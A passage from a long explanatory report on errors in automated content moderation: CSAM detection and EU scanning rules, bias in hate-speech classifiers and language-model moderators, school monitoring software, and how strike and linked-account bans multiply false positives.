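This seems right for misses but too strong for false positives. A company can count false positives by having people check the photos its classifier flags, as Google and the social app Yubo do. To count misses, it would have to check photos that the classifier let through. Singh and colleagues did this with 1,000 random public posts on Bluesky. At Microsoft's rate, people would have to look through a million random private images to find about three of CSAM.

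### A father's photos for the doctor

The best-known mistake with new images involved a Californian father whose account Google disabled in February 2021. The New York Times reported the case in August 2022, calling him Mark. According to the report, his toddler's genitals were swollen and painful, and a nurse asked the parents to send photos before a video consultation during the pandemic. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, which cleared up the infection.

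Mark's phone had automatically copied the photos to Google's servers, and Google locked him out of his account two days after he took them. The photos were too new to be in any hash database, so a classifier must have flagged them. Under Google's procedure, a human reviewer would then have confirmed the flag. Google then searched the rest of the account and also flagged an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark could no longer open the file to check, but he thought it probably showed his wife and son one morning.

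Like the Meta users who have lost accounts over alleged child exploitation, Mark lost far more than the flagged photos. He lost his email, his contacts, the pictures of his son's first years and, because Google was also his mobile provider, his phone number. He explained the infection in an appeal, but Google refused to restore the account and gave no further explanation.

The San Francisco police obtained a warrant for everything Google held on Mark, including his searches, location history and messages. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but couldn't tell him, since his phone number and email no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December 2021. He sent Google the police's findings, but it still refused to restore his account. He considered suing but decided it wasn't worth the likely cost of about $7,000.

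Human review, the usual safeguard, did not help Mark. The reviewer saw the photos the classifier had flagged, but not the nurse's request or the doctor's prescription. The Times also found a father in Texas with an almost identical experience. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and most people in this position have good reason not to talk to a newspaper.

### What the companies report about their errors

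EU rules require companies that scan private messages under the voluntary scheme to publish their error rates. Five companies submitted reports for 2023 and 2024, although Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate an error rate. The Commission compiles their figures:

| Company | What it counts as an error | 2023 | 2024 | Successful complaints, 2023 | Successful complaints, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
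| Google | Hash matches that reviewers did not confirm, out of all matches | 1.14% | 0.54% | 10 of 297 | 19 of 216 |
| Meta | Items restored after appeal, out of all items it acted on | 0.32% | 0.12% | about 11,600 of 254,500 | about 1,800 of 76,900 |
| Yubo | Flags on which moderators took no action | 20% | 13% | about 50 of 1,159 | 0 of 31 |
| LinkedIn | Reversed account restrictions, out of appeals | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 | No complaints | 1 complaint, outcome not given |
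| Microsoft | No rate calculated | – | – | No complaints | No complaints |

The companies define errors so differently that it makes little sense to rank their error rates. Google's rate measures how often its reviewers disagree with its matching software, so most of the errors it counts are caught before they affect the user. If a reviewer makes the same mistake as the software, as in Mark's case, the flag would count as correct.

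Meta's rate counts only the mistakes that people appealed. In 2023, users appealed about 7% of Meta's actions and won 4.6% of those appeals. Dividing the restored items by all actions gives 0.32%, which would be the true error rate only if Meta had made no mistakes in the other 93% and had decided every appeal correctly. If unappealed actions were wrong as often as appealed ones, the rate would be 4.6%. The true rate may lie between these figures, but it could exceed both if Meta wrongly rejected appeals.

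Yubo's much higher rate is for new images and grooming (adults approaching children online to abuse them), while Google's is for known images. One would expect this gap because new images and grooming are harder to detect, and it is the best evidence in the report that matching is more accurate than classification. The report can't show this for a single company because none of them gave separate figures for each technology, although the rules require them to.

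Google's figures are also hard to reconcile with the accuracy usually attributed to matching. The Commission cites an estimate from testing that PhotoDNA produces at most one false positive in 50 billion. Wilde mentions an industry figure of one in a trillion, but nobody has published a method for it. Google uses other matching software, but if its error rate were also one in 50 billion, its 18 unconfirmed matches in 2023 would imply about 900 billion scanned images. Microsoft processed only 11.7 billion items worldwide that year. Most of the 18 probably came from looser settings, doubtful entries in the database or reviewers who disagreed with whoever had listed the image. Estimates of how often codes match by chance don't include these causes.

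The complaint figures don't show how well the appeals process works. Between 0 and 9% of complaints succeeded, which could mean that the companies are nearly always right or that they rarely change their minds. The Commission says it can't draw conclusions from these numbers. No company reported a case in which a user went to court. The list of five companies is also incomplete. It omits Discord, which was the source of 1,510 of the reports that the Czech authorities received in 2024.

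### What happens when the reports reach the police

Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA, received about 205,000 reports from NCMEC in 2024. The BKA's president said that just over half were criminally relevant under German law and that the office forwarded 16,000 cases to state authorities, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*.

Nearly half of the reports were legally irrelevant, but a report can be irrelevant even if the software was right. American companies report what appears to break American law, and the same picture may not be a crime in Germany. Sweden gave the Commission a similar explanation for the gap between the reports it receives and the crimes it investigates. The irrelevant reports presumably include false matches too, which could in theory make up almost half of all reports. Google's figures for known images suggest that the share is far lower, at least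 for matching.

The drop from over 100,000 relevant reports to 16,000 cases doesn't measure error either, because several reports can concern one user, as Sweden also noted, and the BKA currently identifies a suspect from only about 75% of its leads.

A correct match can still lead the police to an innocent person. In 2024, prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations because the people reported to them had done nothing wrong. Criminals had hijacked their social media accounts and used them to post abuse material, according to a senior prosecutor cited by Wilde. A prosecutor had to read each file before dropping it, and the unit has only 13 prosecutors, who completed almost 15,000 investigations in 2025.

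According to the BKA, 40% of suspects in cases of child and youth pornography are minors. Some of them share pictures of their own bodies out of curiosity, under pressure from friends or for recognition.

### The case for scanning

Platforms still have good reason to look for abuse images. A known image harms the child again each time someone shares it, and matching software can stop the sharing without anyone looking at the innocent photos it doesn't flag. The Internet Watch Foundation, which maintains one of the main hash lists, argues that the method is effective and protects privacy.

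A new image may be the only lead to ongoing abuse, but a hash list can't detect it until somebody else has found it. The number of new images is also growing quickly, because offenders can now generate them. NCMEC's reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. Grooming often leaves no image to match, and reports of it concerning the EU rose from about 7,700 in 2022 to 106,000 in 2024.

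The police lose leads when companies stop scanning. Reports about EU users from chat, messaging and email services fell from 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024. NCMEC attributes a worldwide fall in reports partly to services that introduced end-to-end encryption, which prevents them from reading messages, and stopped looking for abuse.

It is harder to say how many children scanning has saved. EU countries reported 22,473 identified victims in 2024, but 19,344 were in Germany, whose figure includes cases unrelated to the internet. Austria counts only children identified through NCMEC reports, and it found six. Convictions are just as hard to trace to scanning. Sweden, which lists only those that followed from NCMEC reports, had 123 in 2022 and 14 in 2024.

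The Commission concludes that scanning appears to contribute significantly to protecting children. It says the data are insufficient to determine definitively whether the intrusion is proportionate, but that nothing indicates it isn't. That lack of contrary evidence carries little weight when companies and governments have left out so much of the data. The Commission's stronger argument is that no one could set a minimum number of rescued children needed to justify scanning, given what abuse does to each child.

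### The EU's temporary scanning rules

Since December 2020, EU law on the confidentiality of communications has covered chat apps and webmail, so companies need an exemption to scan private messages. A temporary regulation provided one from 2021. On 26 March 2026 the European Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228, according to *CSAM Regulation* (Pingen, 2025), and the exemption expired after 3 April.

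The gap lasted almost four months. Member states adopted a replacement on 23 July, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Parliament's president had steered it through with what *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) calls a political manoeuvre. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) applies until 3 April 2028. It permits scanning but does not require it, and it excludes audio and end-to-end encrypted messages.

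The regulation addresses several of these failures. A person must confirm new images and suspected grooming before the company reports them. Matches with known images don't need this check, so a wrong entry in a database could still get an innocent user reported to the police. Companies must correct errors without delay, and when they remove content or block an account, they must tell the user how to complain to them or a data protection authority, and how to go to court. The human check probably wouldn't have protected Mark, since Google already had one, but he would have learned where else he could complain.

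Companies must publish error rates for each technology, with the first reports due in early 2027. The old rules also required this, and no company complied. The Commission will prescribe a standard form. It also prescribed one in November 2024, but the companies did not use it for their 2024 reports, arguing that it had come too late.

Negotiators are still arguing about permanent rules. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming, while others would accept a narrower scope, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), from the community site anoni.net. Parliament wants to allow searches only for known images, among specific suspects and with a judge's approval. These limits would protect privacy. They would also greatly reduce false positives, because they exclude the least accurate technology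 and most of the innocent people. But they would prevent the search for unknown victims, which child-protection groups consider essential.

Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. But Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that a leaked proposal from the Irish presidency would remove their explicit protection from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that companies could then scan messages on users' phones before encryption. Breyer (2026), a long-standing opponent of the plans, writes in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have called on the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning.

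Wilde suggests treating the two technologies separately. Companies that match known images would have to publish how their software performs on real traffic. Authorities could order a search for new images only after someone has registered a plan for measuring its errors. The next round of talks is due on 8 December 2026. If it fails, the temporary rules stay in force until April 2028.

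## Classifying text: hate speech, threats and self-harm

Threats and hateful remarks rarely repeat earlier ones word for word, so matching posts against a list of known examples catches few of them. Platforms therefore check text mostly with classifiers, along with simple keyword filters. As with the photos Mark took for the doctor, whether a post breaks a rule often depends on information the software doesn't have, such as who wrote it and to whom.

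### How a word comes to count as abuse

To build a text classifier, a company collects many posts and pays people to label each one, for example as toxic or harmless. Software then adjusts the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The model learns whichever patterns in the text predict the labels, including accidental ones, without being given a definition of abuse.

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that an early toxicity classifier at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. Jigsaw had trained the classifier on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments.

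These figures let us estimate what a model would learn about the word "gay". If 9.6% of 100,000 comments are toxic, as in the researchers' test set, there are 9,600 toxic comments. The word appears in 3% of those, or 288, and in 0.5% of all the comments, or 500. So 288 of the 500 comments containing the word, or 58%, are toxic. The other words in "I am a gay man" are too ordinary to change this estimate much, so a site that removes everything scoring above 0.5 would remove this self-description.

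The same calculation for other words in the data gives very different results:

| Word | Toxic comments with the word | All comments with the word | Share that is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 288 | 500 | 58% |
| queer | 29 | 60 | 48% |
| homosexual | 77 | 200 | 38% |
| Muslim | 19 | 100 | 19% |
| black | 67 | 600 | 11% |
| heterosexual | 2 | 30 | 6% |

Jigsaw's model was a neural network, which can take the surrounding words into account, but its training data had too few harmless comments containing "gay" for it to learn when the word is harmless. Toxic comments in the data also tended to be short, which probably made the model more likely to mislabel a harmless five-word sentence as toxic.

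Later datasets have the same problem. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that in HateXplain, a collection of labelled posts, 85% of the sentences with neutral words for minority groups were labelled "hate speech".

### When the labels are wrong

In the Wikipedia example, the model would learn the wrong pattern even if every label were correct. People who label posts also make mistakes, and a model learns those mistakes.

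*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. The researchers used software to estimate from each tweet's vocabulary whether it was in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. Tweets in this dialect were considerably more likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive".

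The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection wrongly labelled 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English more typical of white users. The other classifier wrongly labelled 26.0% of the first group and 4.5% of the second as abusive. Both classifiers were also more likely to pass offensive tweets as harmless when they were in the English more typical of white users. On a separate set of tweets whose authors had stated their race, tweets by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to be labelled offensive.

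Perspective, Jigsaw's widely used toxicity classifier, had the same weakness. It scored "I saw him yesterday" as 6% toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in the dialect, as 95% toxic.

The study assumes that tweets in one dialect are no more toxic on average than tweets in the other. This assumption is hard to verify, but the 46.3% figure depends on it less because it covers only tweets that the annotators had considered inoffensive. If the annotators were biased against the dialect, they would have marked some harmless tweets as offensive, and the true error rate would be higher.

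### Counter-speech and reclaimed slurs

Ordinary test sets come from the same source as the training data and share its biases, so they tend to hide these errors. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck* to test for them directly. They interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate and asked what moderation systems get wrong. Several mentioned counter-speech, in which people quote or refer to a hateful remark to condemn it.

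The resulting test has 3,728 short English sentences in 29 categories. Most of the sentences come from templates such as "I hate [group]", which the researchers filled in with seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. Eleven categories contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones. Five people checked each sentence, and the researchers dropped templates that led to disagreement, so the test contains only cases with a clear answer.

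They tried it on four classifiers. Two were commercial products, Perspective and SiftNinja, which got these shares of sentences right:

| Kind of sentence | Correct answer | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike of a group | Hateful | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Direct threat against a group | Hateful | 100% | 4.5% |
| Neutral mention of a group | Harmless | 84.1% | 100% |
| Slur reclaimed by the group it targets | Harmless | 28.4% | 18.5% |
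| Quotation that condemns hate | Harmless | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Denial, such as "No [group] deserves to die" | Harmless | 3.8% | 96.2% |

Perspective seems to have detected hateful phrases without accounting for how the writer used them, so it caught every threat but also flagged most sentences objecting to one. SiftNinja did well on most of the harmless sentences only because it flagged so little. It did badly on reclaimed slurs, so it probably relied mainly on slurs to identify hate speech.

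### What has improved since then

Newer language models do far better on this test. In September 2026, Wang and Song (2026, *Same Sentence, Different Construct*) gave the same sentences to four of them: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The average of each model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones was between 95.3% and 96.6%. MiniMax classified 84.4% of quotations that condemn hate correctly. Wang and Song single this out as a weakness, but it is more than five times Perspective's result.

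The improvement is recent. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested small open models and found that Llama-3 wrongly flagged 94% of the quotations and 71% of the reclaimed slurs. Llama-3 flagged only 8% of neutral mentions of a group, so the error Dixon and colleagues had found was already much rarer. HateCheck has been public for years, so the newest models may have seen its sentences in training, and their scores could overstate the improvement.

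Some of the remaining errors affect the same people as before. GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people but at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 mistakes about Black people involved reclaimed slurs.

The models also miss abuse of women. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech but the same sentence about women as personal dislike. Across identical templates, it missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than hate against the other groups. GLM called a threat to murder "that woman" a hyperbolic expression of frustration but recognised the same words about a trans person as an explicit threat. The early classifiers in the HateCheck study also missed more hate against women, so the problem has persisted despite a complete change in technology.

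Real posts with reclaimed slurs are much harder to classify than HateCheck's sentences. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems and Perspective on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and they considered about 59% of the uses reclaimed. The systems' agreement with these judgements, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Nearly all the scores for the n-word were negative. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use.

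The test used older models, such as GPT-4o, and WildGuard was designed to check conversations with chatbots. The comparison also puts the software at a disadvantage, because the human judges were told to assume that the author belonged to the group. A moderator usually doesn't know whether this is true, and someone outside the group could write the same words as an insult.

There is less evidence of progress on dialect. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, gave text in African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times as high as text in standard American English. Larger language models may have related problems. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that the filters developers use to clean training data disproportionately remove text in African American English. This is only indirect evidence about moderation,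 and repeating the 2019 study directly with current models would be more informative.

Many smaller sites buy moderation as a service, and the choice of supplier can matter more than the state of the technology. Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five such services in 2024. On one set of online comments, Perspective flagged 3.3% of harmless comments, Amazon's service 7.5% and Google's text moderation service 58.4%. Of 400 sentences about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385. On ToxiGen, a dataset of hate expressed without slurs, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of harmless sentences but missed 75.4% of hateful ones.

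The researchers also replaced words for majority groups with words for minorities in otherwise identical sentences. Words for LGBTQ people raised the hate score in every service. OpenAI's service was the least biased overall. The companies may have changed their products since the study, but a site that bought one in 2024 without testing it had little way of knowing what errors it would make.

### Languages with less training data

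Most of this research concerns English. In other languages, companies often have fewer labelled examples and fewer moderators who could correct the software.

Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR to review its moderation of posts during the fighting between Israel and Palestinians in May 2021. BSR concluded in 2022 that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content relative to the number of users. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its software searched Arabic posts much more actively and missed more violations in Hebrew.

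The Arabic classifier was also probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for more common dialects. Meta had trained it on decisions by human reviewers, some of whom did not understand the dialect well. Sap and colleagues had found a similar cause of bias in English. BSR considered the bias in Meta's classifier unintentional. Meta later introduced a Hebrew classifier, which addresses the missed violations in Hebrew but not the wrongful removal of Arabic posts.

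The best newer evidence comes from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, a study in which native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from a single day in September 2022. On average, only 0.29% were hateful. The classifiers tested did particularly badly in the non-European languages. GPT-5.1, a large language model from 2025, found most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging a great many harmless ones.

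Staffing widens the gap. In the study's simulation, about 1,000 moderators could prevent most engagement with hateful tweets in German, while Arabic would need at least ten times as many for the same result. At the staffing levels the platform reported, Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained effectively unmoderated. Spanish and Portuguese have plenty of training text, so a lack of data can't be the whole explanation.

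Arabic speakers can therefore suffer from both wrongful removals and missed hate speech, and there are too few moderators to notice either. Five months after the day in question, 80% of the hateful tweets across all eight languages were still online.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the original test to ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of these languages have no direct equivalents. To cover them, each language would need its own examples, written by people who know how its speakers use such words.

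### When people disagree about the rule

Some apparent errors occur because the model applies a different rule from the test. All four of Wang and Song's models misclassified the same 26 HateCheck sentences. In 24 of these, the models flagged attacks on individuals or on groups without legal protection, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels these as not hateful because it defines hate speech as abuse of protected groups. On a platform that bans all personal abuse, flagging them would have been correct.

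Even moderators who work under the same rules often disagree. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.3 million decisions made over five years in 24 Reddit communities, where volunteers moderate and write many of the rules. In about one in seven cases, two or more moderators made conflicting decisions. Disputes were most common over matters such as trolling and hate speech, where much depends on what the author meant, and were rare over formatting. Cases involving suicide made up 1.5% of disputed cases and almost none of the undisputed ones.

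Nearly half of the disputed decisions came from cases involving a bot. In 93% of the disputes where a bot acted first and a person made the final decision, the bot removed a comment and a person then approved it. Many of these bots search for keywords. One removed a comment because the word "entrenched" matched "tren", an entry in a filter for transgender topics. Another classified a European user's joke about being a "europoor" as racism.

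A removal can be wrong even if no one disputes it. In some political communities, a filter removed comments containing the word "idiot", including one whose author was using it about themself. Moderators there rarely reversed such removals. The number of reversals therefore depends on how carefully people check the filter's decisions as well as on how often it is wrong.

Alipour and colleagues also gave six language models the rules and description of each community and asked them to judge 24,000 comments, half of which moderators had finally removed. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on cases that human moderators had decided without dispute, where guessing would score about 0.5. It scored 0.51 on cases that human moderators had disputed. A better model might not improve much on this, since the final decision in a dispute may depend partly on which moderator reviewed the comment last.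 The models also saw each comment without the rest of its conversation, and moderators often remove a whole conversation for reasons that don't appear in every comment.

Companies can reduce disagreement by writing more precise rules, but only if the model applies the rule it is given. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested this with three rules. One prohibits offensive wording but allows mild, joking or quoted uses. Another prohibits harmful intent, and the third prohibits practical instructions for causing harm. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" breaks the intent rule but not the instructions rule, because it contains no instructions, yet Llama flagged it under both.

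The researchers gave each rule separately to four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the wording rule, the models flagged many comments that only joked or quoted someone. Under the intent rule, Gemini found 25% of the violations in one set of online comments, and GPT-5.2 found 33%. When the rules on intent and instructions required different answers for the same text, the models got both answers right in 6 to 53% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, compared with the 25% expected from flipping a coin for each answer.

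The correct answers in this test came from fixed formulas applied to another model's ratings of the texts. Five people checked 200 of these answers, and their majority view matched 82 to 98% of them, depending on the rule. Individual reviewers agreed with one another only 70 to 83% of the time. The exact scores are therefore uncertain, but errors in the labels are unlikely to explain such frequent failures. The same models did well on the original labels, which mix several rules together, so a good score on an ordinary benchmark is weak evidence that a model can follow a particular platform's policy.

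### Monitoring pupils' messages

Many American schools use software such as Gaggle to scan what pupils write on school accounts for signs of violence or self-harm. A false positive in a school can lead to an arrest, whereas on social media the user usually loses a post or an account.

In a 2025 investigation of these systems, the Associated Press obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle had sent the school district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials considered almost two thirds of them non-issues, and more than 200 were false alarms about homework. Pupils in a photography class were called to the principal's office because the software had supposedly found nudity in their pictures. It had already deleted the photos, but some pupils had copies that proved it wrong.

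In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl's classmates teased her about her tanned skin and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. Software flagged the comment, and police arrested her before the morning was over. Her mother said she was interrogated, strip-searched and kept in a cell overnight. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest, a psychological evaluation and 20 days at an alternative school. Her mother called the comment wrong and stupid but said the context showed it wasn't a threat.

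Gaggle's chief executive said that the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished it had treated the incident as a teachable moment. His point about the punishment is fair, because the software found a sentence that an adult should probably have discussed with the girl, and people decided to involve the police. But Tennessee requires schools to report threats of mass violence to the police, so a company that sells such alerts there can expect some of them to lead to police involvement.

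Officials in Lawrence said that the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and that they had changed its settings to reduce false alarms. If it did detect that many, tolerating two false alerts for every real one could be reasonable, provided that a false alert leads only to a short conversation with a counsellor. A false alert does much more harm if it leads to the police or a hospital. In Polk County, Florida, almost 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations. Some of these may have saved a child's life and others may have been needless and frightening, but the total doesn't show how many there were of each.

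### What reduces these errors

Dixon and colleagues tried to correct their classifier by balancing its training data. In the example with 100,000 comments, 288 toxic comments contain "gay", which is 58% of all comments with the word. Adding 2,500 harmless comments that contain it would lower that share to the overall average of 9.6%. They did this for a range of identity terms, using 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they could assume were harmless.

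The differences in false positive rates between identity terms shrank by 29%, and the classifier remained about as accurate overall. Adding the same number of random passages did not help, so the improvement came from balancing the data rather than adding more of it. But somebody has to think of the terms in advance, and the method can't correct bad labels.

Context can improve the labels themselves. In an experiment by Sap and colleagues, annotators said a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their judgements. This fell to 33.1% when the researchers told annotators which dialect the tweet was probably in and asked them to consider the author's likely race. A platform could give its reviewers similar information, but it would have to guess people's race from the way they write, which many users would find offensive. Showing reviewers the conversation around a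 post is less sensitive and would probably have been enough for them to understand the Tennessee girl's joke.

Reviewers who know the dialect and the community need less explanation. The choice of reviewers matters because their views affect the labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to object to anti-Black language. Local reviewers would also address one of the main causes BSR identified in Arabic. However, they cost more and don't settle every case, since even the native speakers who labelled the 540,000 tweets agreed only moderately on what was hateful.

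Language models are a cheaper option because a platform can change its written policy without training a new model. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the models' instructions, the judgements of four systems improved and those of two got worse. One of the improved systems, ShieldGemma, became more lenient towards both kinds of use, so it would also miss more real abuse. The models' explanations repeated the wording of the definitions even when the decision was wrong, which could make a bad decision look more justified than it is.

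Wang and Song gave their models HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the models did not miss significantly fewer attacks on women. The definition mentions national origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 began to miss hate against immigrants it had previously caught, on the grounds that the list did not include them. A platform could probably correct this by adding a word to its policy, which is much easier than retraining a classifier. To find such side effects before users do, it would have to test every wording change on examples with known correct answers.

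## Banning accounts: strikes, linked accounts and age estimates

A wrong decision about a post does more damage when the platform also uses it to judge the person who posted it. Platforms usually do this by recording strikes and banning people who collect too many.

### How strikes add up

On Facebook, the first strike usually brings only a warning. Meta's *Restricting accounts* lists the later penalties. People with two to six strikes temporarily lose some features, such as posting in groups. The seventh strike blocks all posting for a day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for a week, and the tenth and any later ones for 30 days. People who keep breaking the rules after that can lose their accounts.

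Meta moved its heavier penalties to the seventh strike in 2023. According to Silicon Republic, Meta argued that most people respond well to a warning and an explanation, and that the new system would still remove those determined to break the rules. According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, a strike expires after a year, Meta doesn't count most violations in posts more than 90 days old, and several posts removed at once may count as a single strike. Without such limits, a faulty new classifier could get someone banned within hours by flagging their old posts.

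Meta also lets people remove a first strike by taking a short course on the rule. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* describes a survey in which over 44% of Instagram respondents said they hadn't known the rule, and over 36% said Meta had misunderstood their post. The course removes the strike for the second group too, but it doesn't address their complaint.

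Suppose a platform bans anyone with five strikes. A beautician posts ten harmless photos a day, and each has a 0.1% chance of a false strike because bare skin can resemble nudity. That makes 3.65 false strikes a year on average. If the errors are independent, the number on the account at any time follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events:

| Circumstances | Average number of false strikes on record | Chance of five or more strikes on a given day |
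|---|---|---|
| Strikes expire after a year | 3.65 | 30% |
| Strikes expire after a year, but appeals remove half of the false ones | 1.83 | 4% |
| Strikes expire after 90 days, as on TikTok | 0.9 | 0.2% |
| Strikes expire after a year, and the beautician also has two deserved ones | 3.65 | 71% |

The chance of a ban at some point over several years is even higher, because the account only has to reach the limit once. In this example, winning half of the appeals cuts the risk from 30% to 4%, so appealing over one harmless photo can be worth the trouble even when it doesn't seem so.

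### Bans without a series of strikes

Some violations lead to a ban the first time. Meta's *Disabling accounts* gives posting child sexual exploitation content as an example, and Meta treats some threats of violence and drug offences the same way. For these violations, a single false positive is enough to ban someone wrongly. On a platform with a billion posts a day, an error rate of one in a million would still wrongly ban up to 1,000 people a day.

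People can also lose an account without posting anything that breaks a rule. Meta says it may disable accounts for liking or saving prohibited content, or for belonging to a group it has removed for severe violations. Someone who joined such a group years ago and never looked at it again could presumably lose their account.

Other bans rest on signs of fraud, spam or automation. On 17 October 2026, during nationwide protests against President Trump, Instagram took down the account of No Kings, the group behind them. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) reports that the account was offline for about 90 minutes and couldn't post again until after 5 p.m. Meta first said that posting, sharing or commenting very frequently can trigger its automated systems. Its engineers then traced the suspension to "reading" activity, according to Deccan Chronicle's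 *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026). The News International's *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (2026) reports that a tool linked to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had gone through posts and hashtags about four times as fast as a human.

If that is right, Meta's software correctly detected automation. The mistake was to suspend a well-known political group for it, and such mistakes will probably become more common as more people let AI tools use their accounts. The Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta's safeguards should have caught the error. It also wanted to know why No Kings wasn't in Meta's cross-check programme, which guarantees important accounts a human review before a penalty, and criticised Meta for wrongly applying its fraud rules to the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Lula, during an election. Cross-check might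 have prevented the No Kings suspension, but it doesn't protect ordinary users.

### Penalties that spread

Meta's *Account Integrity* policy lets the company disable a person's other accounts if it has disabled one of them, as well as accounts that have a "close linkage" with a network of offending accounts. This is reasonable, because an abuser with a spare account could otherwise continue within minutes.

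But disabling linked accounts together also multiplies errors. If someone has four linked accounts, each with an independent 1% chance of a wrongful ban, and a ban on one disables all of them, the chance of losing all four is 1 − 0.99^4, or 3.9%.

Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, lost the Instagram accounts of a podcast and an equipment rental service because Meta had banned the Facebook account linked to them. Ströbele Romero (2026) writes in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that Meta gave no specific reason for the original ban. Bans can apparently also extend to relatives. An Atlanta woman told WSB-TV that Meta had disabled her account and her teenage daughter's over alleged child sexual exploitation (*2 moms say Meta wrongly shut down their Facebook, Instagram*).

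Reversing a ban on one account doesn't necessarily restore the accounts linked to it. In a public comment on the Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), an American user says Meta reversed a false accusation of child exploitation and restored the post and the Facebook account. The linked Instagram account stayed disabled, and the user found no way to appeal. This is only one person's report, but the fault it describes should be easy to prevent. If a platform disables an account only because it is linked to a banned one, reversing the original ban should automatically restore the linked account.

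### The Meta bans of 2025 and 2026

By the summer of 2025, tens of thousands of people were complaining that Meta had wrongly banned them from Facebook or Instagram. More than 500 contacted the BBC, and many said that Meta had accused them of child sexual exploitation. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes a 21-year-old Texan who could only guess that the software had reacted to a photo of her and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops. Meta restored her account about seven hours after the BBC raised her case.

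A former teacher in London spent a month appealing against the same accusation, and the BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case and confirmed the ban. At the end of July, Meta restored his Instagram account and apologised. Hours after the BBC asked about the case, Meta banned him from Instagram again, and this time from Facebook too. It restored the Facebook account two days later. The first reversal may not have cleared whatever had triggered the original ban, which seems more likely than Meta learning something new about him before the second ban.

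In June 2025 Meta acknowledged a technical error that had affected some Facebook groups, but it denied a wider problem with Facebook or Instagram accounts. Its Korean branch apologised for users' "frustration" after the country's regulator asked for an explanation, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026).

The complaints continued in 2026. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) relays several cases from the New York Times, including a couple in Portugal who taught English to almost a million followers until Meta accused them of fraud. Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about, and that its new AI makes fewer mistakes than its staff. Even if that is true, people the older tools wrongly banned still need someone to review their cases. Wells (2026) reports in *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after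 unexplained suspensions* that in September Meta restored the accounts of LGBTQ+ venues, publications and community figures after a series of suspensions.

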